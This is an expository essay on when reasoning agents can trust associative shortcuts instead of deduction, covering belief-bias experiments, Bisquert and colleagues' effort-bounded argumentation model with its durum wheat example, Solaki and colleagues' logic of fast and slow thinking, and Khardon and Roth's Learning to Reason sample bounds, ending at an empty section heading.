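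An agent can test a shortcut for a slow step against its own deductions. Suppose the ferry program has to answer visitors within a second but is idle at night. It can use that time to deduce the answers to 300 typical questions and count how many the shortcut gets right. If the shortcut were wrong 1% of the time, it would answer all 300 correctly only about one time in twenty, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. The program can run this test without observing the shop, and it can deliberately include rare and difficult questions. However, the test measures only how well the shortcut agrees with the program's knowledge base. If the shop has bought an oven and nobody has told the program, even a shortcut with a perfect score will repeat the program's mistakes about bread.

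The visitor who has never heard of the ferry can't test his association in this way, because he has no deductions to compare it with. If he has seen fourteen windy mornings, all without bread, his link may still be wrong as often as 19% of the time, because a link that bad would hold on fourteen mornings in a row about one time in twenty ($0.81^{14} \approx 0.05$). To learn more he must wait for more windy mornings, and he has to assume that future mornings will be like past ones. But his evidence comes from the shop itself, so if it had an oven, he would have seen the bread.

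The two also have different alternatives. An agent facing a demanding step can choose between guessing and deducing, but the visitor can't deduce, so he has to compare trusting the wind with going to look, asking someone or admitting that he doesn't know. Suppose the walk to the shop takes 20 minutes and a wrong guess loses him an hour. Even a link that is right only 81% of the time then loses him about 11 minutes on average, so he can sensibly trust it before he knows how good it is. If a wrong guess would lose him ten hours, even a link that is right 95% of the time loses him 30 minutes on average, so he should go and look.

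A false addition can also lead to other false beliefs. If the visitor knows that the café makes its sandwiches with bread from the shop, he will deduce on a windy morning that the café has no sandwiches. That step is sound, but he can't tell from the conclusion that it depends on a guess. An agent can limit the damage by labelling every conclusion that depends on an association, so it knows which ones to reconsider if the association fails.

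An agent often can't tell whether a premise is missing or it just hasn't found the derivation. To be sure that a premise is missing, it would have to establish that no derivation exists, which is as hard as the problem that made it look for a shortcut. A search that runs out of time may have been one step from finding a derivation. Until the agent finds one, it is safer to treat the answer as an addition to its knowledge base, not a consequence of it. Otherwise it will be as confident in a guess as in something its knowledge base supports.

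### Chaining, new information and running backwards

If B follows from A, and C follows from B, then C follows from A, but associations can't be reliably chained in this way. Suppose a ferry doesn't run on 50 days a year, 45 because its owner lays it up for the winter and 5 because of autumn gales. For a local man, "gale" brings to mind "no ferry", which is always right, and "no ferry" brings to mind "laid up for the winter", which is right 90% of the time. If he follows both associations during an autumn gale, he will conclude that the ferry has been laid up, which is wrong every time. The second association is right on 45 of the 50 days without a ferry, but the autumn gales account for the other 5.

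Errors build up even when the links don't interfere with one another. Suppose a conclusion takes ten associative steps, each step is right 95% of the time regardless of the others, and one wrong step spoils the result. The chance that all ten are right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

Valid deduction has a related weakness, because its premises may be uncertain. If a conclusion follows from ten premises, it can be false only when at least one of them is false. The chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances, so if each premise is 95% probable, the conclusion has a probability of at least

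$$1 - 10 \times 0.05 = 0.50.$$

In the worst case, no two premises are ever false together, and the conclusion is false whenever any premise is. If the premises are independent, the chance that they are all true is again about 60%.

Deduction still has two advantages. First, the 50% is guaranteed however the errors are related, whereas the man by the lake combined a perfect link with a 90% link and was never right. Second, the risk in deduction comes from the number of uncertain premises, not the number of steps. A faultless thousand-step calculation from one premise that is 95% probable leaves the conclusion at least 95% probable, while a thousand independent associative steps at 95% each would almost certainly include a mistake.

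New information can also make an association unreliable. Suppose the shop had no bread on 95 of the last 100 windy mornings. The ferry had come in early to avoid the gale on five of the hundred, and the shop had bread on four of those five. The shelves were therefore empty on 95% of all windy mornings, but on only 20% of those when the ferry came early. In deduction, a new premise never removes a consequence, because it can only cross out more rows of the truth table. If someone told the ferry program that the shop had bread, it could still derive from its three old statements that there was none. The contradiction would be a sign that at least one of its statements was false.

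Reversing an association is risky as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes associations as working equally well in both directions if all else is equal, though it seldom is. People who always hear "salt and pepper" in that order will think of pepper after salt more easily than salt after pepper. Someone may think of green on hearing "toucan" but rarely of toucans on seeing green, because green has many other associations. Quillian used one-way links from an object's name to its properties, and noted that a program would need reverse links to recognise an object from its properties.

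A link that comes to mind equally easily in both directions may be more reliable in one direction than the other. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 households, 250 have cats and 50 buy Sheba, and 48 of those 50 buyers also have cats. Inferring that a household has a cat because it buys Sheba is right 96% of the time, but inferring that it buys Sheba because it has a cat is right only 19% of the time.

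### Belief against logic

People often make the same mistake with logical statements. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* (Kosourikhina and Handley, 2025) begins with the argument that all flowers need water and roses need water, therefore roses are flowers. Many people accept it, although it relies on the converse of the first premise, that everything that needs water is a flower. The mistake is obvious if one replaces "roses" with "humans". In studies with abstract content, where beliefs about roses can't help, people still accept inferences of this form about 60% to 70% of the time.

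Belief bias is the tendency to accept or reject an argument because of what one believes about its conclusion. It can make people reject valid arguments, such as this example from De Neys (2006): "All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales can walk." The conclusion follows, but it is absurd because the first premise is false.

In the classic experiments, which Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard published in 1983, people had to judge whether a conclusion followed from the premises, regardless of whether it was true. They accepted the following proportions:

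| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Both logic and belief affected the answers. Belief made a difference of 33 percentage points for valid arguments and 61 for invalid ones. *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?* used a shorter test of six arguments. Its participants were right 99% of the time when belief and logic agreed and 55% when they conflicted.

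In 2005, Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes compared people who judged arguments under the usual conditions with people who had to answer within 10 seconds. The time limit substantially increased belief bias and reduced the number of logically correct answers. De Neys burdened people's memory instead, and found that this harmed their reasoning only when belief and logic conflicted.

These results fit dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two types. Type 1 is fast and automatic and uses little working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Type 2 is slow and deliberate and depends heavily on working memory. In the best-known version, Type 1 produces an answer, often from belief or association, and Type 2 sometimes corrects it. On this account, a time limit or a memory task leaves more of the quick answers uncorrected.

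These experiments give participants the premises, so a participant who answers from belief is using it in place of an effortful deduction, and the experimenter can score the answer against that deduction. But a wrong answer in the laboratory can be sensible elsewhere. Someone who wants to learn about whales, rather than follow an experimenter's instructions, should take the conclusion "whales can walk" as a reason to doubt the premise that all mammals can.

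Belief bias doesn't by itself prove that people have two kinds of thinking. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes several other explanations. One is that people accept believable conclusions uncritically and examine unbelievable ones more thoroughly. Another is that people consult their beliefs only when a conclusion is consistent with the premises but doesn't follow from them.

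### Quick answers that are logical

Later experiments make it harder to equate fast thinking with association and slow thinking with logic. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reports that time pressure and memory load make analytical answers only slightly less common. In other experiments, people gave a quick answer and then could reconsider. The great majority of those who ended with the analytical answer had given it the first time. So extra time may help some people, as Evans and Curtis-Holmes found, but most correct answers don't seem to depend on it.

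De Neys and others also found that people who give a belief-based answer are often slower and less confident when that answer conflicts with logic. De Neys concluded that these people have a logical intuition, but their beliefs overpower it. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* supports this view using problems about how common something is in a group, and concludes that Type 1 thinking can detect logical structure.

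Solaki, Berto and Smets, in *The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking*, accept that the fast system is right most of the time and build both kinds of thinking into one logic. When new information arrives, the fast system reorders the possible worlds by how plausible they seem, typically without using any of the agent's resources. An agent who learns that Paul is French, for instance, may immediately rank worlds where he likes red wine as more plausible. The slow system uses resources for each inference, as in Smets and Solaki's logics that track the resources each reasoning step uses. The fast system doesn't exclude any worlds, so the agent can still discover that Paul hates wine.

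Kosourikhina and Handley doubt that the intuitions are about logic. A person might accept any argument whose conclusion repeats parts of the premises without adding or removing a "not". This habit gives the right answer for modus ponens but the wrong one for the backwards step from "the ferry is not sailing" to "there is a gale". In some earlier studies, people seemed to like valid arguments more than invalid ones even when nobody asked them about validity, but this preference disappeared when researchers controlled for such surface features.

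When people judge invalid arguments that are commonly accepted, they also tend to show more signs of conflict, such as slower responses or lower confidence, if the conclusion is unbelievable than if it is believable. This makes sense if their intuition is that the conclusion follows, since only an unbelievable conclusion would then conflict with it. It is hard to explain if they are intuitively sensitive to formal logic, because logic and belief conflict when the conclusion is believable.

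The older evidence for two systems has a similar weakness. Sloman relied on cases where people seem to believe two contradictory answers at once. In the best-known case, people read that Linda is 31, outspoken and concerned about social justice, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 80% to 90% choose the second, which cannot be more probable than the first. Many still feel drawn to it after they accept why it is wrong, and Sloman took this as a sign that an associative system and a rule-based one had each produced an answer.

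Gigerenzer and Regier reply that the wording may explain the popular answer. Between 30% and 40% of people seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not active in the feminist movement. Another 18% or so seem to read the second statement as asking how likely she is to be a feminist if she is a bank teller. On either reading, the popular answer is reasonable. This weakens the argument from contradictory beliefs, but it doesn't show there is only one system.

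Someone who wants to use a shortcut in place of deduction doesn't need to settle that dispute, but does need to find out whether the shortcut follows the logic of a question or something that usually accompanies the logic. A test consisting only of modus ponens wouldn't show the difference, because the matching habit would get a perfect score. The score also depends on how often the logic and what usually accompanies it lead to different answers. A reasoner who is right 99% of the time when belief and logic agree, and 55% when they conflict, will score about 95% if one question in ten involves a conflict, and 77% if half do.

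## A model that mixes logical rules and associations under an effort limit

Bisquert and colleagues (2017) model an agent that reasons partly by logic and partly by association. They treat an association as another if-then rule, usually one that takes less effort to use than a logical rule. A chain of reasoning can then mix the two, and the agent can follow any chain whose total effort is within its limit.

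They developed this version for the durum wheat project, where agronomists, economists, sociologists and computer scientists had to judge one another's proposals for growing wheat and making pasta. They wanted to predict which arguments these people would accept, and to detect when someone accepted one for a bad reason.

### Two separate systems, then one

Three of the four researchers had first modelled quick and careful thinking as separate systems. In *Four Ways to Evaluate Arguments According to Agent Engagement*, Bisquert, Croitoru and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2015) gave each agent a table of associations and a separate knowledge base. How an agent treats an argument depends on how engaged she is. An unconcerned agent ignores it, and an enthusiastic one only checks whether its conclusion matches an opinion she already has. A quiescent agent relies on her associations with the conclusion and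 the speaker, while an engaged agent uses only her knowledge base.

Their example is a man called Alex, whose beliefs imply that immigration doesn't reduce the number of jobs. He has just watched a documentary about the terrible conditions some immigrants live in, so he now associates immigration with something he disapproves of. When his wife says that immigration leads to fewer jobs and so we should reject it, he is tired, relies on the association and agrees. A few days later he works through her argument, finds that its premise contradicts his beliefs, and rejects it.

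Alex uses either his associations or his beliefs, whereas the 2016 conference paper by Bisquert and colleagues let a single chain contain both kinds of step. That paper used propositional logic and gave the agent separate stores of opinions and preferences, along with a ranking of chains from better to worse. The 2017 paper drops the separate preferences, no longer makes the ranking part of the agent, and uses a richer language with rules about whole classes of things, such as "wheat contains proteins".

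The 2017 version is also more lenient when the agent cannot connect a premise to its conclusion. In the 2016 version, the agent had to reach the conclusion from the premise alone, and it could reject the argument if it failed. In the 2017 version, the agent may use everything it holds to make the connection, and the argument is only "weakly rejectable" if it still fails.

### How the model works

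An agent in the 2017 model consists of four things:

- **Beliefs** ($B$) are facts and rules about the world, such as "Miradoux is wheat".
- **Opinions** ($O$) are statements about what the agent likes, dislikes or doesn't care about.
- **Associations** ($A$) are if-then rules that someone has translated from pairs of ideas.
- **Effort** ($e$) is a number for each belief, opinion and association, which is higher the harder it is for the agent to use. It is infinite for anything the agent doesn't know.

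A reasoning path is a sequence of these statements that leads from the agent's information to a conclusion. The effort of a path $R$ is the sum of the efforts of its steps:

$$\text{Eff}(R) = \sum_{r \in R} e(r).$$

Recalling a fact also counts as a step. The agent can use only paths that fit within its effort budget. Bisquert and colleagues say the budget may depend on the agent's mood, knowledge and interest in the subject, but they don't specify how.

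An argument is a premise and a conclusion. The premise doesn't have to support the conclusion, because the speaker may be mistaken or trying to manipulate the audience. The agent asks three critical questions:

1. Does the conclusion clash with what I hold?
2. Does the premise clash with what I hold?
3. Does the premise, together with what I hold, lead to the conclusion?

"What I hold" includes associations as well as beliefs and opinions, and a clash is any path that ends in a contradiction. The answer to a question is "yes" if the agent can follow a suitable path within its effort limit, and "no" otherwise.

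An argument is rejectable if the agent can find a path to a clash within its effort limit. It is acceptable if the agent can link the premise to the conclusion within that limit and the remaining effort isn't enough to find a clash. It is confusing if the agent can't complete a path for any of the questions within the limit. These are only potential verdicts. The same argument can be both acceptable and rejectable, because the model has no rule for how an agent divides its effort among the questions.

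### The wheat example

Someone argues that Miradoux, a variety of durum wheat, is very good because it contains protein. In the model, the premise is "Miradoux has protein" and the conclusion is "I like Miradoux". The listener is an expert in life cycle analysis, the study of a product's environmental effects from production to disposal. Six of the things she holds matter here:

| Label | What she holds | Effort |
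|---|---|---|
| B1 | Miradoux is wheat | 10 |
| B5 | If something is wheat, it has protein | 10 |
| B6 | If something has protein, it is a nutrient | 10 |
| O3 | Liking a thing and not caring about it are incompatible | 10 |
| A1 | If something is a nutrient, I like it | 1 |
| A2 | If something has protein, I don't care about it | 1 |

To link the premise to the conclusion, she starts from "Miradoux has protein". She then uses B6 to reach "it is a nutrient" and A1 to reach "she likes it". The effort is 10 + 1 = 11.

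To attack the premise, she starts from the same place and uses B6 and A1 to conclude that she likes Miradoux. She then uses A2 to conclude that she doesn't care about it, and O3 to recognise the contradiction. The total effort is 10 + 1 + 1 + 10 = 22.

To attack the conclusion, she starts from "I like Miradoux". She concludes from B1 and B5 that it has protein, from A2 that she doesn't care about it, and from O3 that this is a contradiction. The total effort is 10 + 10 + 1 + 10 = 31.

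Her verdict therefore depends on her budget:

| Effort budget | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 11 | Confusing | She can't afford any of the paths |
| 11 to 21 | Acceptable | She can afford the link but no attack |
| 22 to 32 | Acceptable and rejectable | She can afford the link or an attack, but not both |
| 33 or more | Only rejectable | She can afford both the link and the attack on the premise |

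A listener with an effort limit of 25, for example, might use 11 to find the link, leaving 14, which is too little for an attack. She might instead use 22 to attack the premise and never look for the link. With a limit of 33 she can do both, so the extra effort means she can only reject an argument she could have accepted before. By the 2016 definition of "rejectable", the argument would also be rejectable with a limit below 11, because she can't find the link.

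### Why the verdict changes

The listener's beliefs neither support the argument nor show that it is wrong, so this is not a case of careful thought correcting a hasty association, as Alex's was. Beliefs in this model never mention liking, and none of her opinions connects nutrients with things she likes. However long she reasoned from her beliefs and opinions alone, she would find neither the link nor a conflict, and the argument would stay confusing because it lacks a premise that A1 supplies.

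Her own beliefs imply, by B1 and B5, that Miradoux has protein, so a false premise isn't why she rejects the argument either. The contradiction arises because A1 makes her like Miradoux and A2 makes her indifferent to it. Without A2, she would never find an attack, and the argument would be acceptable at every budget from 11 up.

What she holds is already contradictory before anyone offers her an argument. She can start from B1, use B5 and B6 to conclude that Miradoux has protein and is a nutrient, and then apply A1, A2 and O3. This path takes 42 units of effort. The first two critical questions are only about whether she can reach a contradiction, not whether the argument contributed to it. So with a budget of 42 she has grounds to reject every argument, even one on an unrelated topic such as ferries. It would be sensible for her to give up one of the two associations after discovering this,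 but the model has no way to do that.

An earlier version of the example, in *Towards an Understanding of Human Persuasion and Biases in Argumentation* (Bisquert, Croitoru and colleagues, July 2016), had the opposite result. It used nearly the same beliefs and associations but lacked O3, so liking Miradoux and not caring about it didn't count as a contradiction. The listener could find no clash, and the argument stayed acceptable no matter how long she thought. Adding O3 is reasonable, but it changed a thoughtful listener's verdict without giving her any new information about wheat.

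The particular effort figures matter much less. If every belief and opinion takes effort $b$ and every association takes $a$, the three paths take

$$b + a, \qquad 2b + 2a, \qquad 3b + a.$$

The link always takes the least effort, so the listener always finds a reason to accept the argument before a reason to reject it. The verdict changes because the link has two steps and each attack has four. It would change even if associations took as much effort as beliefs. At 10 each, the argument would become acceptable at an effort limit of 20, also rejectable at 40, and only rejectable at 60.

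### Where the associations came from

Bisquert and colleagues took the beliefs from written knowledge about durum wheat. The full set has about 865 facts and 30 rules. One rule is that durum wheat is of better quality if it grows where rapeseed grew before.

Associations are harder to collect because they differ from person to person. *Extending GWAPs for Building Profile Aware Associative Networks* (2016) describes a game for collecting them called KAT (Knowledge AcquisiTion). KAT is a game with a purpose (GWAP), which means that people do useful work by playing it. Players see a concept such as "pasta quality", enter words that it suggests and rank them by relevance. They can also mark each word as something they like, dislike or don't care about. They earn points for words that others with the same background have already given.

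For the 2017 paper, nine experts from the wheat project and 15 computer science students played the game on 15 concepts, giving 1,623 associations, or about 4.5 per player for each concept. For "pasta quality", the experts' top answers were yellowness, colour and protein content, while the students' were Italy, cooking time and price. For "couscous processing", the experts thought of semolina, rolling and durum wheat, but the combined list had "Arab" and "tajine" near the top because there were more students than experts. Predictions of an expert's associations based on the combined list would often be wrong.

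Bisquert and colleagues therefore prefer to divide people into the narrowest possible groups, but these can be very small. Seven of the nine experts specialised in processing wheat, which leaves only two in life cycle analysis, the listener's group in the wheat example.

The scoring also encourages players to guess what others like them would say. Bisquert and colleagues wanted this because they were looking for typical associations, but they note that a player may give associations she doesn't use herself. The results are therefore better suited to predicting what a group will think than what any one member will think.

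Turning the answers into rules can introduce errors too. In the life cycle experts' list for "pasta quality", "nutrition" is marked as liked and "protein nature" as something they don't care about. The two associations in the wheat example seem to come from these entries. A person can consistently value nutritious pasta without minding what kind of protein is in it. These attitudes conflict only when someone translates them into "I like every nutrient" and "I don't care about anything that has protein".

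### Has anyone tested the verdicts?

As of 2017, Bisquert and colleagues had not compared the model's predictions with people's judgements. They called this their main next step and said the difficulty was making sure that participants used only the beliefs and associations in the model. No test of the wheat verdicts seems to have been published since.

Three of the four avoided that difficulty in a later experiment on what people conclude from contradictory information. Hecham, Bisquert and Croitoru (2020), in *A formalism unifying Defeasible Logics and Repair Semantics for existential rules*, asked 41 computer science students to imagine that they were engineers reading sensors of unknown reliability. The sensors reported that an object had properties with names like S and T, so participants couldn't rely on their knowledge of the world. The experiment involved no associations or effort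 budgets, so it doesn't test the 2017 model.

One result raises a doubt about how the model handles contradictions. The sensors reported that an object had properties S, Q and T. Participants also knew that anything with S has V, that nothing has both S and Q, and that nothing has both V and T. One could object to T by reasoning that the object has S, therefore has V, and therefore can't have T. But this objection depends on S, which is in doubt because it conflicts with Q. Thirty of the 41 participants answered that they could say the object had T.

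Most participants apparently didn't let a doubtful objection count against T, but the 2017 model does. In the wheat example, the listener's case against the argument depends on A2, even though A2 conflicts with A1. If people treat conflicting associations as these students treated conflicting sensors, the model will predict too many rejections.

### What the effort figures leave out

The model counts the effort of using a path but not of finding it. Bisquert and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that a later version could account for how many rules might apply at each step. The omission matters most when the answer to a question is "no". An agent that wants to be sure there is no four-step attack has to rule out every four-step path. If ten rules could apply at each step, that would be 10,000 paths, and the model doesn't count the effort of checking them.

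Someone who hasn't done this search may have missed an attack, but the model treats her as if none existed whenever the attack would exceed her remaining budget. An argument is therefore acceptable to more people when its flaws are hard to find. In the wheat example, the argument stops being acceptable at a budget of 11 + 22 = 33. If the easiest attack took 100 units instead of 22, the argument would remain acceptable up to a budget of 110. A manipulative speaker could exploit this by choosing arguments with well-hidden flaws.

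Bisquert and colleagues say a possible remedy is to require an agent to spend a minimum amount of time looking for objections before it accepts anything. The minimum could depend on how complex the agent's knowledge base is or how much harm an error could do.

The agent also has to start again for each question in this model. When the wheat listener attacks the premise, her first two steps are B6 and A1, which she has already used to find the link. If she could keep the result, she would need only A2 and O3 to complete the attack. Together, the link and the attack would take 22 units of effort instead of 33. Bisquert and colleagues chose not to allow this, because the effort of a path would then depend on the order in which the agent asked the questions. But someone who has just concluded that she likes Miradoux is unlikely to forget it before the next question.

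The wheat example is about a missing premise, but the model can also represent an association that saves a costly step. Suppose that the ferry program has to evaluate the argument "a gale is blowing, so the shop has no fresh bread". Its two rules about the ferry take 10 units of effort each. Suppose that it also has an association from gales directly to empty shelves, which takes 1 unit. Bisquert and colleagues define three orderings for comparing such paths:

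| Ordering | Prefers the path with | Path it picks here |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | less effort on associations | the two ferry rules (0 against 1) |
| Fast | less effort on beliefs and opinions | the association (0 against 20) |
| Compact | less effort in total | the association (1 against 20) |

They hope to use these orderings in later work to decide which arguments an agent accepts. In the 2017 model, the effort of a "yes" is always the effort of the easiest path, as in the compact ordering. A program with an effort limit of 1,000 would therefore still be treated as answering by association, even if a wedding party depended on the answer.

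None of the orderings depends on how often an association is right. Bisquert and colleagues suggest that effort might partly make up for this, because an association that is very easy to make may also be strong, and using it may not weaken a path much. But ease is a poor guide to accuracy. The documentary made it very easy for Alex to connect immigration with misery, but that connection gave him no information about jobs.

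Bisquert and colleagues say that their paper, despite its effort budget, doesn't deal with bounded rationality, which they leave for future work. That is fair because, although the budget determines which paths an agent could follow, the model has no standard for judging whether the agent spends its effort well.

The agent in the 2017 model can use only what it already holds, but an agent that lacks a premise might do better to look for it. *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of logics that could describe this option. The logics label each piece of evidence with the budgets that would be enough to observe it, which separates what an agent could observe in principle from what it can observe within its budget. A visitor who wonders about the bread could then check whether his budget covers the walk to the shop.

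### The logic of fast and slow thinking

Solaki and colleagues also combine effortless and effortful thinking, but they represent associations as a ranking of worlds instead of a set of rules. Their agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it finds most plausible. Some of these worlds can be impossible, but none can contain both a statement and its direct denial.

When the agent receives new information, the fast system moves every world where the information is true ahead of every world where it is false and otherwise leaves the order unchanged. The slow system works like Smets and Solaki's step-cost logics, where each inference uses up resources and updates or removes impossible worlds.

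For example, Jill believes that 90% of patients survive the first month after an operation. She has concluded that the operation is safe, but not that 10% of patients die. She has 15 units of time and 9 of memory, and modus ponens takes 3 units of time and 2 of memory. If she applies it to "if 90% survive, 10% die", she reaches a new conclusion and has 12 units of time and 7 of memory left. Applying it to "if 90% survive, the operation is safe" uses the same resources but only repeats a conclusion she already has. The logic describes both outcomes but not how she would know which inference to choose, and here too the search uses none of her time or memory.

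Solaki and colleagues use the logic to describe how stereotypes can mislead. A waiter has to serve a vegan dish, a meat dish and a fish dish to Jack, Jill and John. He knows that Jack is an animal rights activist and that John nearly always has meat, so he believes that Jack ordered the vegan dish and John the meat. It follows that Jill ordered the fish, but the waiter doesn't draw that conclusion because he vaguely assumes that Jill, who is close to Jack, shares Jack's views. Then he overhears that John is having fish. His fast system immediately ranks the worlds where this is true as most plausible, and after a moment's reasoning he concludes that Jill must be having the meat.

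The modeller uses the stereotype about Jill to explain ranking first an impossible world that lacks the conclusion about her. The waiter himself does not reason from the stereotype. Bisquert and colleagues could write it as an association, "if someone is close to Jack, that person orders vegan food". Their waiter would then conclude that Jill had ordered the vegan dish, and would find a contradiction if he remembered that there was only one. This seems closer to what people usually mean by a stereotype, since it produces a specific wrong belief.

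Framing is the tendency to respond differently to the same facts when they are worded differently. In Solaki and colleagues' example, someone in a hospital waiting room hears that 10% of patients die within a month of an operation. She believes it at once, but doesn't believe that 90% survive until she has applied modus ponens. In Hintikka's theory she couldn't believe one without the other, because the two statements are true in the same worlds. The example doesn't explain why the death rate sounds more frightening. Solaki and colleagues suggest adding a logic of preferences to explain that. The 2017 model could represent it directly, with one association from deaths to dislike and another from survival to liking.

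Their last example concerns anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first figure one hears. A shopper sees a phone with a tag that lists an original price of 1,200 and a shop price of 1,100. Her fast system accepts both figures, her slow system deduces that the phone is a bargain, and she buys it. This doesn't capture what is puzzling about anchoring. As Solaki and colleagues say themselves, a figure can influence people even when it is clearly arbitrary and irrelevant. The shopper takes the tag as information about the phone and reasons correctly from it. If she knew the figure was arbitrary, it would give her fast system no new information about the price.

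The two models differ most in how they treat exceptions. With a ranking of worlds, an agent that expects Paul to like red wine because he is French can learn without contradiction that he hates it. In the 2017 model, the corresponding rule is that everyone who is French likes red wine, so Paul's dislike of it produces a contradiction. Most associations have exceptions, so the ranking represents them better.

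It would also handle the wheat example better. The listener might find it most plausible either that she likes Miradoux or that she doesn't care about it. If the two seemed equally plausible, she would believe neither. Her most plausible world could contain both attitudes only if it were an impossible world where she had overlooked the conflict. Slow reasoning could expose the conflict and remove that world, and she would turn to the next most plausible one. She would change her mind about her own attitudes instead of rejecting a premise that her beliefs support.

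However, the 2017 model is better at mixing deduction and association. The wheat listener first deduces that Miradoux is a nutrient, and this conclusion then brings to mind that she likes it. That cannot happen in Solaki and colleagues' logic, because anything the agent has deduced is already true in all the worlds she finds most plausible. Treating it as new information would leave those worlds the most plausible, so her beliefs wouldn't change.

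The models also differ in what an agent gains by thinking longer. In Solaki and colleagues' logic, the agent can use extra effort only to apply sound rules, so any new belief follows from beliefs it already had. In the 2017 model, a higher effort limit allows longer paths, which may contain more associations. In the wheat example, the link uses one association and the attack on the premise uses two. So when that model predicts that an agent will change its verdict after more thought, the later verdict is not necessarily better supported.

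Bisquert and colleagues mainly want to predict what people will accept, whereas Solaki and colleagues also want to say how people should reason. Solaki's group objects that the standard theory requires the impossible, and offers a rule that finite agents can follow: "Be rational until, *ceteris paribus*, you run out of cognitive steam."

This may still demand too much, since on an ordinary morning the islander does better to trust the wind even if she has time for the deduction. The phrase *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal", allows for such exceptions. Solaki and colleagues mention that nobody should make logical deductions while crossing a busy street. But their logic doesn't include the cost of a mistake or how often the fast system is right, so the islander can't use it to decide when to stop deducing.

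## Learning to answer without deducing, and what can be guaranteed

An association is only worth using if it is right often enough, and none of the models above gives an agent a way to find out how often it is right. That depends on the world, so the agent has to learn it from experience. In the 1990s, the computer scientists Roni Khardon and Dan Roth worked out how much experience is enough, in a framework they called Learning to Reason.

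### Meeting the world before the questions

In the traditional approach, someone writes a knowledge base and the agent deduces answers from it. In Learning to Reason, the agent first spends time in its world and stores whatever it finds useful. It is then asked whether various statements follow from how the world is, meaning whether they are true in every case that can occur there. On the island, "if a gale is blowing, the shop has no fresh bread" follows if a gale and fresh bread never occur on the same day, even if nobody has written down a rule about the ferry.

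During the learning period, the agent may observe cases as they come up, or describe a case and ask whether it is possible. It may also get yes-or-no practice questions and be told after each answer whether it was right. If it wrongly says that a statement follows, it also receives a counterexample, a possible case where the statement is false.

The agent succeeds if both the learning and the answering take polynomial time. It never has to state the rules of its world, and it can store its experience in any form that makes the questions easy to answer.

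### How many cases are enough

The simplest method is to store $m$ random cases and answer "yes" if the statement is true in all of them. A "no" is always right, because the agent has stored a counterexample. A "yes" is wrong if the statement has exceptions but none of them are among the stored cases.

If a statement is false in at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, the chance that $m$ independent cases all miss the exceptions is at most

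$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

Let $Q$ be the set of questions that someone might ask, and $|Q|$ the number of them. The chance that at least one such statement gets past the stored cases is at most $|Q|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this below a small number $\delta$, the agent needs

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|Q|}{\delta}.$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$ and a million possible questions, $m$ is 1,843. If each case has 100 yes-or-no variables, the stored cases take about 23 kilobytes, while no computer could store the whole truth table. The agent answers a question by looking through the stored cases, however long the shortest proof would be.

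The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. *Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning* (Ge and Juba, 2026) gives the version for a single statement, which needs 461 cases at the same settings. A million questions need only four times as many. Even if $Q$ contains every statement that fits into 1,000 bits, about 70,000 cases are enough. With probability $1-\delta$, all the answers are right together, so the guarantee holds even if the questioner looks through the agent's memory before choosing a question from $Q$.

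Khardon and Roth limit this guarantee to what they call fair queries, which either follow or fail in more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. The agent may get other queries wrong. The cases must also be complete, so that the agent can tell whether a statement is true in each one, and they must be drawn independently from the distribution that the questions are about. A diary of 1,843 consecutive mornings contains less information than the formula assumes, because a gale that lasts three days gives three similar entries.

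### Exact answers from a few well-chosen cases

Khardon and Roth also showed how an agent can get every answer right, including those that depend on rare exceptions. To do this, it has to store particular cases instead of random ones.

Take the first two ferry statements without the report of a gale. They leave rows 4, 5, 6 and 8 of the truth table possible. Suppose that visitors only ask whether certain things never happen on the same day, such as a gale and fresh bread. The program can answer all these questions from two rows:

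- row 4, with a gale, no ferry and no bread
- row 5, with no gale, a ferry and fresh bread

Row 6 has only a ferry and row 8 has none of the three, so neither contains a combination that row 5 lacks.

The program can learn these two rows from its mistakes. It starts with an empty memory, so it answers "yes" to everything. When a visitor asks whether the ferry never sails, it says yes, and the visitor corrects it with row 6, a calm day when the ferry sailed but the shop had no bread. The program asks whether there could also have been a gale that day, and the visitor says no. It then asks whether there could also have been bread, and the visitor says yes, so it stores row 5 instead. Next it wrongly agrees that there is never a gale, and the visitor corrects it with row 4. Neither a ferry nor bread was possible that day, so it stores row 4 unchanged. From then on it answers every question of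 this kind correctly.

For questions that also mention things not happening, the program repeats the procedure with other targets, such as looking for possible cases that come as close as they can to "gale, ferry, no bread". The number of mistakes is at most the number of targets times the number of patterns in the shortest description of the world as a list of alternatives, which logicians call a DNF (disjunctive normal form). Here that description is "no ferry and no bread, or a ferry and no gale", which has two patterns.

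The number of targets stays manageable if each question consists of "or" statements with at most about $\log n$ parts, where $n$ is the number of variables. With 1,000 variables, that means about ten parts. Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, points out that it is surprising that an agent can answer such questions efficiently by combining learning and reasoning. Answering them by deduction is NP-hard, so no method can be fast in every case unless P = NP, and nobody at the time knew an efficient way to learn a DNF from random examples. The combined approach answers the questions without ever finding the DNF.

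This doesn't remove the hard computation. Suppose the agent's world consists of the pairs of whole numbers above 1, smaller number first, whose product is 1591. There is only one such pair, so the DNF has a single pattern, but finding it from the rule means factoring 1591. If the agent wrongly agrees that the smaller number never ends in 7, the correction is the pair 37 and 43. Whoever corrected the agent supplied the factors, so the agent hasn't learned to factor. The result is useful when such cases turn up without computation, as they do every morning on the island. It also requires a short DNF, questions of limited form, and someone who can say whether an imagined case is possible.

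### Right in most cases

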